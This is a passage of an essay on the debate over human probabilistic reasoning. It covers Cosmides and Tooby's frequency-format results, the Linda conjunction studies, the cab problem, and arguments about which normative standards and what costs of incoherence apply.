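This defence works only where the heuristic is accurate. The woman who decides by a single sample may be using her time as well as possible, but anyone who relies on her answers still needs to know that 42% of them are wrong. The principle that "ought implies can" limits what others may demand of her and blame her for, but it does not make her answers more accurate or make inconsistent beliefs true. Similarly, a young child who cannot run a mile in four minutes has done nothing wrong, but is still not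 an excellent runner.

The principle also does not apply to errors that people could have avoided. Almost anyone can check the answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle in a moment. A defender can argue that checking every first thought would take too much effort, which is plausible for a puzzle with nothing at stake but much less plausible for a doctor interpreting a patient's test result, when a minute's arithmetic would correct an estimate of 95% to 2%.

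What people can do also depends on their tools. A doctor who cannot apply Bayes' theorem in her head may still be able to do so on paper. *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition* (Aenugu, 2026) argues that mathematicians have often invented new notation and methods because their memory and patience were limited. Descartes wrote that he used the briefest possible symbols so that he could keep many relations in mind. John Napier, who found long multiplications tedious and prone to error, developed logarithms to replace them with addition.

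## Do the errors survive changes in how the question is asked?

Psychologists have restated the classic probability problems in other words or with other kinds of numbers, without changing the correct answers. The results help to decide between the positions described so far. If people lack the right rules, rewording a problem should help them little. If they have the rules but misunderstand the question, or can apply the rules only to information in a certain form, better wording should lead them to the right answers.

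### The disease problem in counts

In their 1978 study, Ward Casscells and his colleagues gave the disease problem to staff and students at Harvard Medical School, and only 18% solved it. The evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby (1996) gave the same wording to 25 Stanford students. Three (12%) gave the correct answer of 2%, and 14 (56%) said 95%.

Cosmides and Tooby then gave other students the problem in a frequency format, which states probabilities as counts, so the 5% of healthy people who test positive became 50 out of every 1,000. The students imagined a random sample of 1,000 Americans and filled in "___ out of ___" to show how many of the people who test positive have the disease. Of the 50 students, 38 (76%) got it right.

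The new version differs from the original in more than its numbers. It also states that the test misses nobody, which the Harvard version left out, and it explains what a false positive is. Cosmides and Tooby therefore wrote another version that included both clarifications but kept the 5% and the question about one person's chance of being ill. The results for the main versions were:

| Version | Number of students | Share correct |
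|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 25 | 12% |
| Percentages, with clearer wording | 25 | 36% |
| Counts with percentages added in brackets | 50 | 60% |
| Counts only | 50 | 76% |
| Counts, with a diagram to fill in | 25 | 92% |

Clearer wording accounts for part of the improvement. A "false positive rate of 5%" means that 5% of healthy people test positive, but a reader could take it to mean that 5% of positive results are wrong, in which case 95% would be the right answer. When the problem included an explanation of the term, the share of students who said 95% fell from 56% to 32%. But 64% of the students still got this version wrong, compared with 24% of those who saw only counts.

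The diagram had 100 squares, each representing one person, and the disease now affected 1 person in 100. Students circled the squares of people who were ill and filled in the squares of people who tested positive. Then they only had to count. Cosmides and Tooby acknowledge that stricter marking would lower the 92% to 84%, because two students seem to have forgotten that the sick person tests positive. In groups this small, the diagram's advantage over counts alone might be luck, but the difference between 12% and 76% is far too large to be explained that way.

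Nine students solved the clarified version, and seven of them showed their working. All seven had converted the percentages into counts themselves, by imagining a group of people and working out how many would be ill or test positive. The only student whose notes showed an attempt to use Bayes' formula answered 99.905%.

### Why counts help

Cosmides and Tooby explain the improvement by evolution. Nobody can observe the probability of a single event. A hunter who sets out for the north canyon either catches something or doesn't, but he can remember that 5 of his last 20 hunts there succeeded. This count is also more useful than the figure of 25% because it shows how much experience the figure rests on, and he can easily update it to 5 out of 21 after another failure. He can also sort the hunts again by season if he later needs to know about winter.

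Cosmides and Tooby infer that natural selection gave people mechanisms that follow some of the rules of probability but work only on counts. A person with such a mechanism could fail on percentages for the same reason that a calculator built for decimal numbers treats the binary numeral 10 as ten instead of two. In support, they cite research in which people remembered very accurately, and without trying, how often things had happened. Seven-year-olds did as well as adults, and practice made no difference.

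Other psychologists think counts help because they show which groups are part of which, an explanation called the nested-sets account. In the disease problem, 51 people test positive, and one of those 51 is ill. This is harder to see in the percentages, because 0.1% is a share of everyone and 5% is a share of healthy people only. Kahneman and Tversky preferred the nested-sets account and called the evolutionary explanation speculative.

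If the nested-sets account is right, percentages should also help people as long as they show how the groups are related. The disease problem could state that 0.1% of people are ill and test positive, and that about 5% are healthy and test positive. The chance of illness after a positive result is then 0.1 / 5.1, or about 2%. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, review several studies in which people improved without counts once the problem made these relations explicit.

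Gigerenzer and the psychologist Ulrich Hoffrage reply that they claimed an advantage only for natural frequencies, not for every kind of count. Natural frequencies are counts of cases from a single sample, such as the 1 sick person and 50 healthy people who test positive among 1,000. These numbers already contain the base rate, so a person can ignore it and still get the right answer. They add that they had always said natural frequencies make the calculation simpler. This is a fair defence of their original paper, but it weakens the case for a special mechanism, because easier arithmetic alone could explain why people do better.

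A meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs makes it possible to compare counts with pictures. Fenwick and colleagues report its estimates of how many people solve problems of this kind:

| | Without a picture | With a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages or probabilities | 4% | 26% |
| Natural frequencies | 24% | 47% |

Adding a picture to percentages helps about as much as replacing them with counts. This is hard to explain if the mind has a mechanism that works only with counts, unless the pictures help by giving people things to count. But Fenwick and colleagues report that Miroslav Sirota and his colleagues found that more realistic pictures of individual people helped no more than plainer ones.

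Differences between people also count against an automatic mechanism. People remember frequencies about equally well, but they differ widely in how well they solve these problems. Those who are good with numbers do better with both percentages and counts. The psychologist Gary Brase, who favours the evolutionary view, suggests that such people are better at turning a written problem into a form the mechanism can use. This is possible, but it makes the mechanism much harder to test, because almost any advantage of skilled people would then be consistent with it.

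Counts are not always better. When people judged how likely someone was to both have a disease and test positive, they often did better with probabilities than with counts. A written phrase such as "50 out of every 1,000" would also have been as unfamiliar to ancient hunters as a percentage. Cosmides and Tooby themselves point out that people in small hunting and gathering societies have few words for numbers. The nested-sets account explains the results better, although people may still have an inborn talent for noticing how often things happen.

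In the meta-analysis, typically only about a quarter of people solved the problem when they saw natural frequencies without a picture, compared with 76% in Cosmides and Tooby's study. Cosmides and Tooby tested students at a very selective university, and the disease test in their problem missed nobody, so the students had one less number to deal with. Counts make the error much less common, but most people still make it.

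### What people can learn

People who do badly on such problems when given percentages can be taught to solve them. Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught some people to insert probabilities into Bayes' theorem and others to translate them into counts. Almost nobody could solve the problems beforehand. Immediately after the training, about 60% of answers were right among those taught the formula and 75–90% among those taught to use counts. Five weeks later, the formula group had dropped to about 20%, while the other group had forgotten little. But people who had learned the formula and expected a reward for remembering it still scored about 70%, and some of them said they had practised in the meantime.

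Other ways of teaching work too. In a study by Sirota and colleagues, people who learned with pictures improved about equally whether the lesson used chances or frequencies. In another study, advanced medical students had to read the answer off diagrams that already contained all the relevant figures. With one kind of diagram, they succeeded 73% of the time when it showed probabilities and 80% when it showed natural frequencies. Most fourth graders can find the exact answer to a suitable problem when they have natural frequencies and rows of small pictures to count.

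Fenwick and colleagues conclude that counts help beginners but are not the only way to reach a correct answer. This fits Stich's view that competence in reasoning is partly acquired. It fits less well with the strong pessimistic claim that people have only faulty heuristics, since an hour or two of teaching could hardly give someone an entirely new capacity for inference. More probably, people can already reason about groups and their parts, and the lesson shows them how to apply this ability to a test result.

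### Linda in counts

Counts also make people less likely to break the conjunction rule. Gigerenzer proposed asking how many of 100 people who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active in the feminist movement. Cosmides and Tooby cite a 1988 study by Klaus Fiedler in which 70–80% of people broke the rule when they judged probabilities, compared with 20–30% when they judged counts. Gigerenzer argued that the representativeness heuristic could not explain this, because Linda resembles a feminist bank teller just as closely whether people judge probabilities or counts. People who judged by resemblance should therefore have kept making the mistake.

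Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* quotes at length from the angry exchange that followed in 1996. Kahneman and Tversky answered that they had discovered the effect of counts themselves. In their health survey problem, 65% of people broke the rule when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated numbers of men. Reversing the order of the two questions reduced the 25% to 11%. They thought people first judge by resemblance, then correct the answer if they notice that one group contains the other, which is easier to see with counts.

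This explanation implies that asking for counts should help much less when nobody sees both statements. Kahneman and Tversky tested this with a question about 1,000 women like Linda. Of 36 students who estimated the numbers of both bank tellers and feminist bank tellers, 64% obeyed the rule. But when one group estimated only the bank tellers and another only the feminist bank tellers, the second group gave significantly higher numbers.

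Gigerenzer replied that nobody in the separate groups had contradicted themselves. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to saying that a medical trial cannot show one drug is better than another because no patient took both. The comparison is a good one. No single student was incoherent, but the same 1,000 women cannot include more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers, so at least one group's typical estimate was wrong.

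### The adversarial collaboration

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig, who had worked with Gigerenzer, suspected that the word "and" caused the error. An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only friends and people who are only colleagues. Participants might likewise take "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean everyone who is either, which really is a larger group than bank tellers. When Hertwig used this phrase in Munich, 30% of the participants asked which meaning he intended. On average, the participants estimated that 337 out of 1,000 people fit the phrase, while others estimated that 132 were bank tellers. When the phrase was "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", the average estimate was only 125.

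Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to settle the matter by joint experiments, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman call this an adversarial collaboration in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which cannot refer to people who are only one or the other. He predicted that this wording would remove the conjunction effect, and Kahneman predicted that it would not.

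Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda belonged to just one of the critical categories. Participants did the same for James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family, who sounds much more like an artist than a Republican. The three experiments also differed in how many unrelated categories, such as "high school teachers", people judged at the same time. Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people recruited online. They left out the unrelated categories, as in the second of the original experiments. The average estimates, out of 100, were:

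| Experiment | Unrelated categories | Bank tellers | Tellers "and" feminists | Tellers "and are" feminists | Republicans | Republicans "and" artists | Republicans "and are" artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 | 28.9 | 33.1 | 32.0 |
| Second | 0 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 | 19.8 | 42.7 | 20.0 |
| Third | 5 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 | 12.7 | 22.9 | 21.4 |
| 2021 replication | 0 | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 15.6 |

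In the first and third experiments, people gave higher estimates for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers with either wording, as Kahneman had predicted. In the second, the effect vanished when the wording was "and are", as Hertwig had predicted. Kahneman wrote that this result completely surprised him. He suggested afterwards that people who see a single phrase think carefully about its wording, while people who compare several categories rely on resemblance. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" mattered less in the other two experiments. But he pointed out that adding five unrelated categories had mainly lowered the estimates for bank tellers, so an experimenter might be able to create or remove the effect by choosing which categories to add.

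The replication is a problem for both men's explanations of the second experiment. People saw no unrelated categories, yet the average estimate for Linda was about 19 with "and" and 20 with "and are", compared with 10 for bank tellers. So the ambiguity of "and" cannot explain the Linda effect, and seeing one phrase by itself does not reliably make people careful enough to avoid the mistake.

The effect did not appear for James. The averages for the joint categories were slightly lower than the average for Republicans, as the conjunction rule requires. Mellers and colleagues had already suggested that James might produce a weaker effect because people thought Republicans were not much rarer than artists among men like him, which left less room for resemblance to raise the joint estimate.

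The later results fit this suggestion. The effect was absent in the two cases where the likely category (feminists or artists) averaged less than 18 points above the unlikely one. It appeared only with the "and" wording in the two cases where the gap was about 25 points, and with both wordings in the four cases where the gap was more than 33. But there are only eight cases, and the pattern was identified after the results were known. If a group happened to give low estimates for the unlikely category, that alone would widen the gap and enlarge the effect. Researchers would need to test the idea on characters other than Linda and James.

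Samuels and colleagues argue that the two sides disagreed less about human rationality than their rhetoric suggested. Gigerenzer wrote of making cognitive illusions "disappear", but people's success with counts does not make their answers about percentages correct. Kahneman and Tversky never needed to deny that people do better with counts. The experiments of 2001 and 2021 support Samuels and colleagues' reading. They also favour Kahneman on the narrower question of whether people still judge by resemblance when they estimate counts.

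### Base rates that people have reason to believe

Another objection is that participants in the engineer and lawyer study had only the experimenters' word that someone had drawn the descriptions at random. If the psychologists had picked out interesting cases, the numbers of engineers and lawyers in the full set would have been a poor guide to any one person's profession. In 1988, Gigerenzer, Wolfgang Hell and Hartmut Blank let people draw the descriptions from an urn themselves. Cosmides and Tooby report that people took the base rates into account once they could see that the draw was random.

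Cosmides and Tooby raise the same doubt about the physicians at Harvard. Doctors usually test people who already have symptoms, and such patients are much more likely to be ill than 1 person in 1,000. If half of those who take the test are ill, the chance of disease after a positive result is

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95

which is exactly the usual wrong answer. One student at Stanford wrote "95.2%", which suggests that he had started from even odds and calculated correctly. But the problem told people to assume that they knew nothing about the patient's symptoms, and it gave no reason to think that half of those tested were ill. Few of the others who said 95% are likely to have reached it in this way, because the calculation is no easier than the one that leads to 2%.

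By 1996 Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that people sometimes use a stated base rate much more than in their original study, "though generally less than required by Bayes' rule". The urn experiment supports the first part of this statement. It shows that some apparent neglect of base rates is sensible when the story is doubtful, though people who accept the story can still give the base rate too little weight.

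### Described and experienced problems

Even a problem stated in counts is a written description, whereas people outside the laboratory often learn how common something is by meeting one case after another. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, argue that this difference helps explain an abrupt change in psychologists' view of human judgement.

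In 1967 Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reviewed more than 160 experiments on how well people estimate quantities such as averages, correlations and probabilities. They concluded that psychological models of human inference could be based on probability theory and statistics, and wrote that "man gambles well". In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people instead rely on a few heuristics. By 2020 other publications had cited the 1974 article 15,159 times and the 1967 review 497 times.

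The psychologist Ward Edwards led much of the earlier research. He trained in the study of perception, where participants respond to a long series of sights or sounds, and used a similar method to study judgement. In a typical experiment, people saw poker chips drawn one after another from a bag and revised their estimates of what the bag contained. Tversky and Kahneman more often gave people a short written scenario and asked for a single answer. Lejarraga and Hertwig examined 604 experiments from the two traditions and found that written descriptions dominated the research after 1974. They conclude that removing the chance to learn made people look more prone to error.

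This plausibly explains part of the change, but a historical comparison cannot show how much. Psychologists also changed what they counted as success. Edwards called people fairly good statisticians because their judgements moved in the right direction, though not always by the right amount. Kahneman and Tversky would have reported a regular shortfall as a bias. The two groups could therefore have reached different verdicts even with the same method.

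Some evidence suggests that people use base rates they have learned from experience. The Psychonomic Society's *#goCRPI* describes a study by Benjamin Rottman and colleagues in which medical residents read about five patients and judged the probability of each possible diagnosis. The residents then estimated how common each condition was among people who come to the hospital. The diagnoses they judged more probable tended to be the ones they believed were more common. This does not show that they gave prevalence the right weight or that their beliefs about it were accurate. The pattern could also arise because a disease that comes to mind easily seems both common in general and likely in the case at hand.

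Experience does not always lead to good judgement either. Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower asked people to diagnose 250 imaginary patients, 75% of whom had a common disease and the rest a rare one, and told them the right answer after each diagnosis. They then asked them to estimate how often patients with a given symptom had the rare disease. Kahneman and Tversky cited this study as evidence that people ignore base rates even after learning them case by case. Gigerenzer objected that Gluck and Bower had themselves described the base rates as "not ignored, only underused", and that a later study by David Shanks had found no conclusive evidence of base-rate neglect in this kind of task.

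People also made some of the errors described earlier when learning from experience. The people who misjudged whether a list had contained more men or women had heard every name on it. Those who thought suspicious patients drew peculiar eyes had seen the drawings one after another. People can pick up frequencies from experience quite accurately, but only if neither fame nor a prior expectation makes some cases easier to remember than others.

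### Which errors hold up

The tendency to judge by resemblance is the best supported of these findings. A 1972 paper by Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on resemblance and neglect such things as sample size. In a replication published in 2024, 623 people answered nine problems from that paper, and eight of the nine produced the original result. The Linda effect also persists when people estimate counts, at least if they don't see both categories. Resemblance affects answers more in some cases than in others, as James shows.

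Other errors depend heavily on the format of the question. People very often neglect base rates when a problem is stated in percentages, less often when it is stated in counts, and less often still when a picture accompanies the counts. Most people who see both statements about Linda break the conjunction rule when they judge probabilities, but most obey it when they judge counts. These are still real errors, because the right answer to the disease problem is about 2% in every format. But they are poor evidence that people have no grasp of the rules of probability at all.

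Overconfidence about general knowledge also belongs in this group. When people say they are 100% sure of their answer to a question such as which of two cities is larger, they may be right only about 80% of the time. Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked people after every 50 such questions how many they thought they had got right, and the overconfidence disappeared. Kahneman and Tversky replied that in other studies people generally underestimated how many they had got right.

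A correct estimate of the total does not justify overconfidence in the separate answers. If a woman says she is certain of each of 50 answers, she should expect all 50 to be correct. If she expects only 40 to be correct, she should not have been certain of every one. Gigerenzer denies that these two judgements conflict, because he doubts that single events have probabilities. Whether or not they conflict, estimating the total gives her a simple way to discover that she has been too sure of herself.

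A few of the classic findings are doubtful or untested. In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman reported that people think letters such as K are more common at the start of English words than in third place, although the reverse is true. They attributed the error to availability, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. When Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested other letters in 1998, availability did not predict people's estimates. The estimates roughly followed the true frequencies, but were too high for rare letters and too low for common ones. Syed (2023), in *Should we believe in the “belief in the law of small numbers?”*, noted that the 1971 study of research psychologists and small samples gave very few details of its methods and that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had ever replicated it.

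## Which standard should human judgement be held to?

People still judge by resemblance when experimenters reword the questions, but this is evidence of irrationality only if judging by resemblance is a poor way to reason. Kahneman, Tversky and their followers usually judge people's reasoning by the standards of logic and probability theory. Gigerenzer, Cosmides and Tooby, whom philosophers often group together as evolutionary psychologists, have challenged the use of those standards.

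### A grid of eight evaluations

Samuels and colleagues go through their eight kinds of evaluation to show that the two groups hardly disagree about how rational people are. The eight kinds come from applying each of four standards both to people's judgements and to the mental mechanisms behind them.

One standard is the Standard Picture. Two others are accuracy in a mechanism's actual domain, which is all the information in its surroundings that it can process, and accuracy in its proper domain, which is the information it evolved to process. Metal pellets, for example, fall within the actual domain of the toad's feeding mechanism, but its proper domain is presumably limited to insects and similar prey. The fourth standard is optimality, which a mechanism meets if nothing else would work better under the same constraints. An optimal mechanism can still make mistakes, just as the best possible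 visual system would still be subject to illusions.

For each combination, Samuels and colleagues ask whether either group denies what the other asserts, and they find that neither does:

| Standard | Judgements | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Picture | Both groups accept that many answers break the rules and many obey them | Both can accept that some mechanisms follow the rules and others do not |
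| Accuracy in the actual domain | Both accept that many judgements are accurate and many are not | Both can accept that some mechanisms are accurate and others are not |
| Accuracy in the proper domain | Evolutionary psychologists expect accuracy; the other group has not studied the matter | The same |
| Optimality | Does not apply | Evolutionary psychologists think some mechanisms are optimal; the other group need not deny it |

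Gigerenzer seemed to reject the first of these points in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), which says that most so-called errors in probabilistic reasoning do not violate probability theory. But he and his colleagues also say that people reason better with counts, and they teach doctors to convert percentages into counts to improve their diagnoses. Samuels and colleagues write that "if it ain't broken you can't fix it," and both claims do imply that people were reasoning less well before.

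They make a similar point about mechanisms. Suppose the mind has a mechanism that handles counts correctly but cannot process percentages. This would explain why that mechanism does not solve the original disease problem, but not why so many people answer 95%. Another mechanism must produce that answer, and it breaks the rules of probability, as Kahneman and Tversky maintain.

When clearer wording leads more people to the expected answer, the earlier answers were not necessarily errors. If the original question was ambiguous, people may have given reasonable answers to the question as they understood it. That may be true of some answers to the Linda problem. It is a much less plausible defence of a doctor who tells a healthy patient that she is 95% likely to be ill, because he has misinformed her however he understood the question.

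### A quarrel about the norm

Gigerenzer rejected this reconciliation in 2024. He thinks Samuels and colleagues reduced the dispute to how often people depart from logical rationality, as if one side were simply more optimistic than the other. He considers the dispute "firmly normative". The grid covers how well people meet each standard, whereas Gigerenzer wants to know which standard to use and whether a given rule of probability applies to a given question at all.

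Kahneman and Tversky had described the disagreement in much the same way. In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), they wrote of overconfidence, "Our disagreement here is normative, not descriptive." They thought people's stated probabilities should be calibrated, and complained that Gigerenzer seemed unwilling to apply any norm to them.

Samuels and colleagues acknowledge such disputes, although Gigerenzer's reply gives the impression that they don't. They list three real disagreements: how to apply probability theory to particular problems, whether heuristics such as representativeness are defined precisely enough to explain anything, and what "probability" means. But the first and last determine whether the best-known answers were errors, so they are hard to separate from the question of how rational people are.

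### Can the probability of a single event be wrong?

Frequentists hold that a probability is the share of one kind of event within a larger class. They can find the probability of death for fifty-year-old male pub-owners in Bavaria by counting how many of them die in a year. But each pub-owner also belongs to other classes, such as non-smokers or people with heart disease, which have different death rates, so frequentists conclude that the probability of one particular man's death has no meaning. Gigerenzer argued that, for a strict frequentist, no judgement about a single event can violate probability theory. Linda is one woman, so on this view people who think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller do not violate probability theory.

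Kahneman and Tversky called this position "normative agnosticism" and considered it far too permissive. They argued that someone who gives an event a 99% chance of happening and a 99% chance of not happening has made a mistake. They also argued that a particular person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and that most people would call the denial of this false rather than meaningless. The conjunction rule does not require numbers. A bet that Linda is a bank teller and a feminist can never win when a bet that she is a bank teller loses, so anyone who prefers the first bet for the same prize has chosen badly, whatever "probability" means.

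Samuels and colleagues add that the frequentist defence would not clear people of error even if it were correct. If the question about Linda were meaningless, the right response would be "Huh?", as it would be to "Is Linda taller than?", and people who answered it would be making a mistake. If they had known the question was senseless and answered only because the experimenter insisted, their answers should have been more or less random, but most people err in the same direction.

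The philosopher Peter Vranas argues that Gigerenzer's position is less extreme than the label "normative agnosticism" suggests. Gigerenzer is happy for anyone to assign probabilities to single events, but he objects to psychologists imposing this practice on everyone else. He says that by their standard even eminent statisticians such as Richard von Mises and Jerzy Neyman would count as biased. Gigerenzer had two other reasons for doubting that the answers are errors. Statistical norms ignore the content of a question and can therefore conflict with the norms of conversation, and statisticians have conflicting norms of their own. He also notes that "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary speech.

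The argument about ordinary speech is the stronger defence of the participants, and psychologists can test it. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people made the error less often when they chose a bet instead of judging which statement was more probable, but more than half still made it. The word "probable" may account for some of the errors, but hardly all of them.

The frequentist argument also doesn't apply to most of the evidence. Kahneman and Tversky point out that only two of the twelve biases in their 1974 article involve probabilities of unique events. The effect of the wheel of fortune on estimates about African countries, for example, doesn't involve them. Even a frequentist can check single-event probabilities by comparing many of them with how often the events happen. Kahneman and Tversky imagine a surgeon who tells a patient that she is 99% confident he will recover, although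 she is right only 75% of the time when she expresses that much confidence. The 75% is a frequency, and it gives the patient good reason to be upset.

### The cab problem

Another dispute concerns a problem about a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city where it happened, 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and tests show that she identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time in such conditions. The problem is to find the probability that the cab was Blue. Bayes' theorem, with the share of Blue cabs as the prior, gives

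0.15 × 0.8 / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41

The most common answer is 80%, the same as the witness's accuracy. Kahneman and Tversky took this as a sign that people neglect the base rate. According to Gigerenzer, Levi argued in 1983 that people would commit a fallacy if they took the base rate into account in this ambiguous problem.

What makes the base rate questionable is that it describes all the cabs in the city, while the question is about a cab that caused an accident. If Blue drivers are more careless than Green ones, Blue cabs will be more common among cabs in accidents than on the streets. The right answer depends on how the accident rates compare:

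| Accident rate of a Blue cab relative to a Green cab | Probability that the cab was Blue |
|---|---|
| Half as high | 26% |
| The same | 41% |
| Twice as high | 59% |
| About 5.7 times as high | 80% |

The standard answer assumes that the two companies have the same accident rate, which is natural for someone who knows nothing about them, so calling it a fallacy seems too strong. But the problem doesn't state this, and a juror might reasonably refuse to hold the size of a company's fleet against its drivers. Someone who thought the two companies equally likely to be responsible before hearing the witness would be right to answer 80%. However, it is doubtful that most people who give this answer have thought about accident rates.

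Tversky and Kahneman also tried a version in which the two companies were the same size but Green cabs were involved in 85% of the accidents. People then gave the base rate more weight, as we would expect if they had been ignoring the original figure because it described the wrong group. But the result also fits Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation, that people pay more attention to a base rate when it suggests a cause, such as reckless driving. The result therefore does not show whether people had a good reason for ignoring the original base rate.

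The conjunction rule holds whatever the facts are, but Bayes' theorem gives a definite answer only after someone has chosen a prior. A psychologist therefore needs more justification to mark an answer wrong in the cab problem than in the Linda problem. The disease problem falls between them because the stated base rate is the obvious prior, but the problem doesn't say how doctors chose whom to test.

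### Do more able people give the standard answers?

Stanovich and West proposed that differences between people could help show which norms are right. If the standard answer to a problem is correct, people who are better at thinking should give it more often. They compared students' answers with their scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test. Students with higher scores were more likely to give the standard answer on many tasks, including the Linda problem and the abstract version of Wason's selection task, but not on some problems about base rates, including the cab problem.

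This evidence counts against the idea that people give non-standard answers because they have found a more intelligent reading of the question. If that were so, the most able students should have given such answers more often. The exceptions include the cab problem, where there are independent reasons to doubt the standard answer.

But the test scores may not measure good thinking in general. People do well on both the SAT and the experiments by treating a short text as a formal puzzle and ignoring what they know about the world. More able students may also be better at guessing what the experimenter wants. And very able people can agree with a wrong answer. Leibniz thought that two dice are as likely to add up to 12 as to 11, although there are two ways to throw 11 and only one to throw 12.

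### Does incoherence cost anything?

Norms of coherence might also have authority because following them is useful. In 2016 Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, looked for evidence that people who break these norms suffer for it. They searched for the money pumps described earlier and examined research on preference reversals, in which a person chooses one lottery over another but puts a higher price on the one she rejected. Suppose she would choose lottery A over lottery B, but values A at $3 and B at $5. A trader can sell her B for $5, exchange it for A, and buy A back for $3, leaving her with no ticket and $2 less than she started with.

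A search produced 1,036 articles, but only four tested whether people lost money by trading on inconsistent preferences. In one experiment, 33% of preferences were reversed at first, but the rate halved after three rounds of such trading and fell below 5% after the ninth. In another, a group that could trade without limit went from 55 reversals to one after three transactions. Searches for the costs of other inconsistencies found almost nothing, apart from some negotiation studies in which the wording of the options affected students' course grades.

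Arkes and colleagues then asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look, a study in which people divided imaginary bets in a way that broke the conjunction rule. Tversky and Kahneman had found something similar in a dice game with real payoffs. Arkes and colleagues said that these two studies came closest to showing that incoherence harmed people, but that neither tested whether the mistakes would persist once someone exploited them.

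They concluded that there was "little evidence" of costs. A failed search is weak evidence, however, if the studies could not have revealed a cost. More than 99% of the articles on preference reversals could not have done so, because they did not test for one. The four that did suggest that incoherence can lose people money when someone exploits it, and that people soon change their behaviour when the loss is obvious. But outside the laboratory, someone who overpays for insurance may never find out.

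Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) compared the coherence of people's beliefs with their accuracy. They asked 125 academics, almost all of them economists, about screening for prostate cancer, including how common the disease is and how often the test is right. They checked each person's estimates for consistency with Bayes' theorem and for agreement with the medical evidence. Arkes and colleagues report that the correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and that the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

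This is good evidence that coherence does not make people well informed, at least on this subject. But estimates that conflict with Bayes' theorem must include at least one mistake, so checking for coherence can still alert a person to an error, though passing the check does not show that the estimates are right.

Arkes and colleagues also cite an experiment in which incoherence seemed to help. More than 800 people answered 72 problems, and those who violated expected utility theory and made time-inconsistent choices earned more on average. Arkes and colleagues knew of no other study that had looked for such a benefit.

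Some research points the other way. In 2005 Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff found that people who did poorly on a set of judgement problems were more likely to take harmful risks. Arkes and colleagues discount this study because it did not connect incoherence with bad results in the same area of life. In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff gave similar problems to 360 adults and asked about bad experiences that better decisions might have prevented, such as bankruptcy. People with higher scores reported fewer of these, even after the researchers allowed for differences in cognitive ability and social background. But the tests measured calibration and other skills as well as coherence, so it is hard to say which mattered.

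More direct evidence comes from a 2014 study in which the economist Syngjoo Choi and colleagues gave a large sample of Dutch adults a series of choices between risky options and measured how consistent each person was. Scoring one standard deviation higher on consistency was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. This does not prove that consistency makes people richer, because careful people might both save more and pay more attention in an experiment. Still, it is the kind of evidence Arkes and colleagues were looking for, and it weakens the claim that incoherence is unrelated to how people fare.

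### Consistent with what?

Arkes and colleagues also argue that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without knowing what the person is trying to do. They borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen. At a dinner party, Mr Polite declines the last apple in the basket, but he would have taken an apple if there had been two. Adding a second apple reverses his preference between an apple and nothing, which violates a standard rule of consistent choice, even though he is only trying to be polite.

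In *Standard rationality versus inclusive rationality*, Fumagalli (2025) defends the usual rules for preferences against such criticisms by arguing that many apparent violations disappear when the options are described more fully. On this approach, taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, so Mr Polite has not reversed any preference. Fumagalli agrees that the rules would be empty if a defender could redescribe the options whenever someone broke them, so he would allow a new description only if the difference could plausibly matter to the person choosing. Both defenders and critics of the rules therefore need to know about Mr Polite's manners before they can judge his choice.

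Fumagalli mainly criticises a theory by the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, who hold that rational people may have incomplete, inconsistent and changing preferences. He objects that they have not made clear which patterns of choice would count as irrational, which makes their theory difficult to test. His objection resembles the complaint that resource rationality can make any error look optimal.

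He also claims that people who obey the usual rules often do better than they otherwise would. In support he cites, among other works, a book on money pumps by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, but it shows how people who break the rules could lose money, not that they do. His evidence about experience is more persuasive. People break the rules less often when they know the task well and have time and incentives to learn, and they are often willing to revise circular choices once they notice them. This suggests that many people accept the rules, and that psychologists are not simply imposing them.

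Hortal (2025), in *Rationality wars*, agrees with Gigerenzer that Samuels and colleagues underestimated the disagreement, but thinks neither side can win it. In his view, "rationality" is a technical term with different meanings in different disciplines, and no discipline can fix its meaning for the others. He also quotes a late remark in which Kahneman himself called coherence "too demanding", because no one can achieve it, and "too permissive", because it ignores things like regret.

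Hortal is probably right that "rational" can have several meanings, but that does not settle how to judge particular answers. A patient with a positive test result wants to know how likely she is to be ill, and it would not help her to learn that 2% is rational in one discipline and 95% in another.

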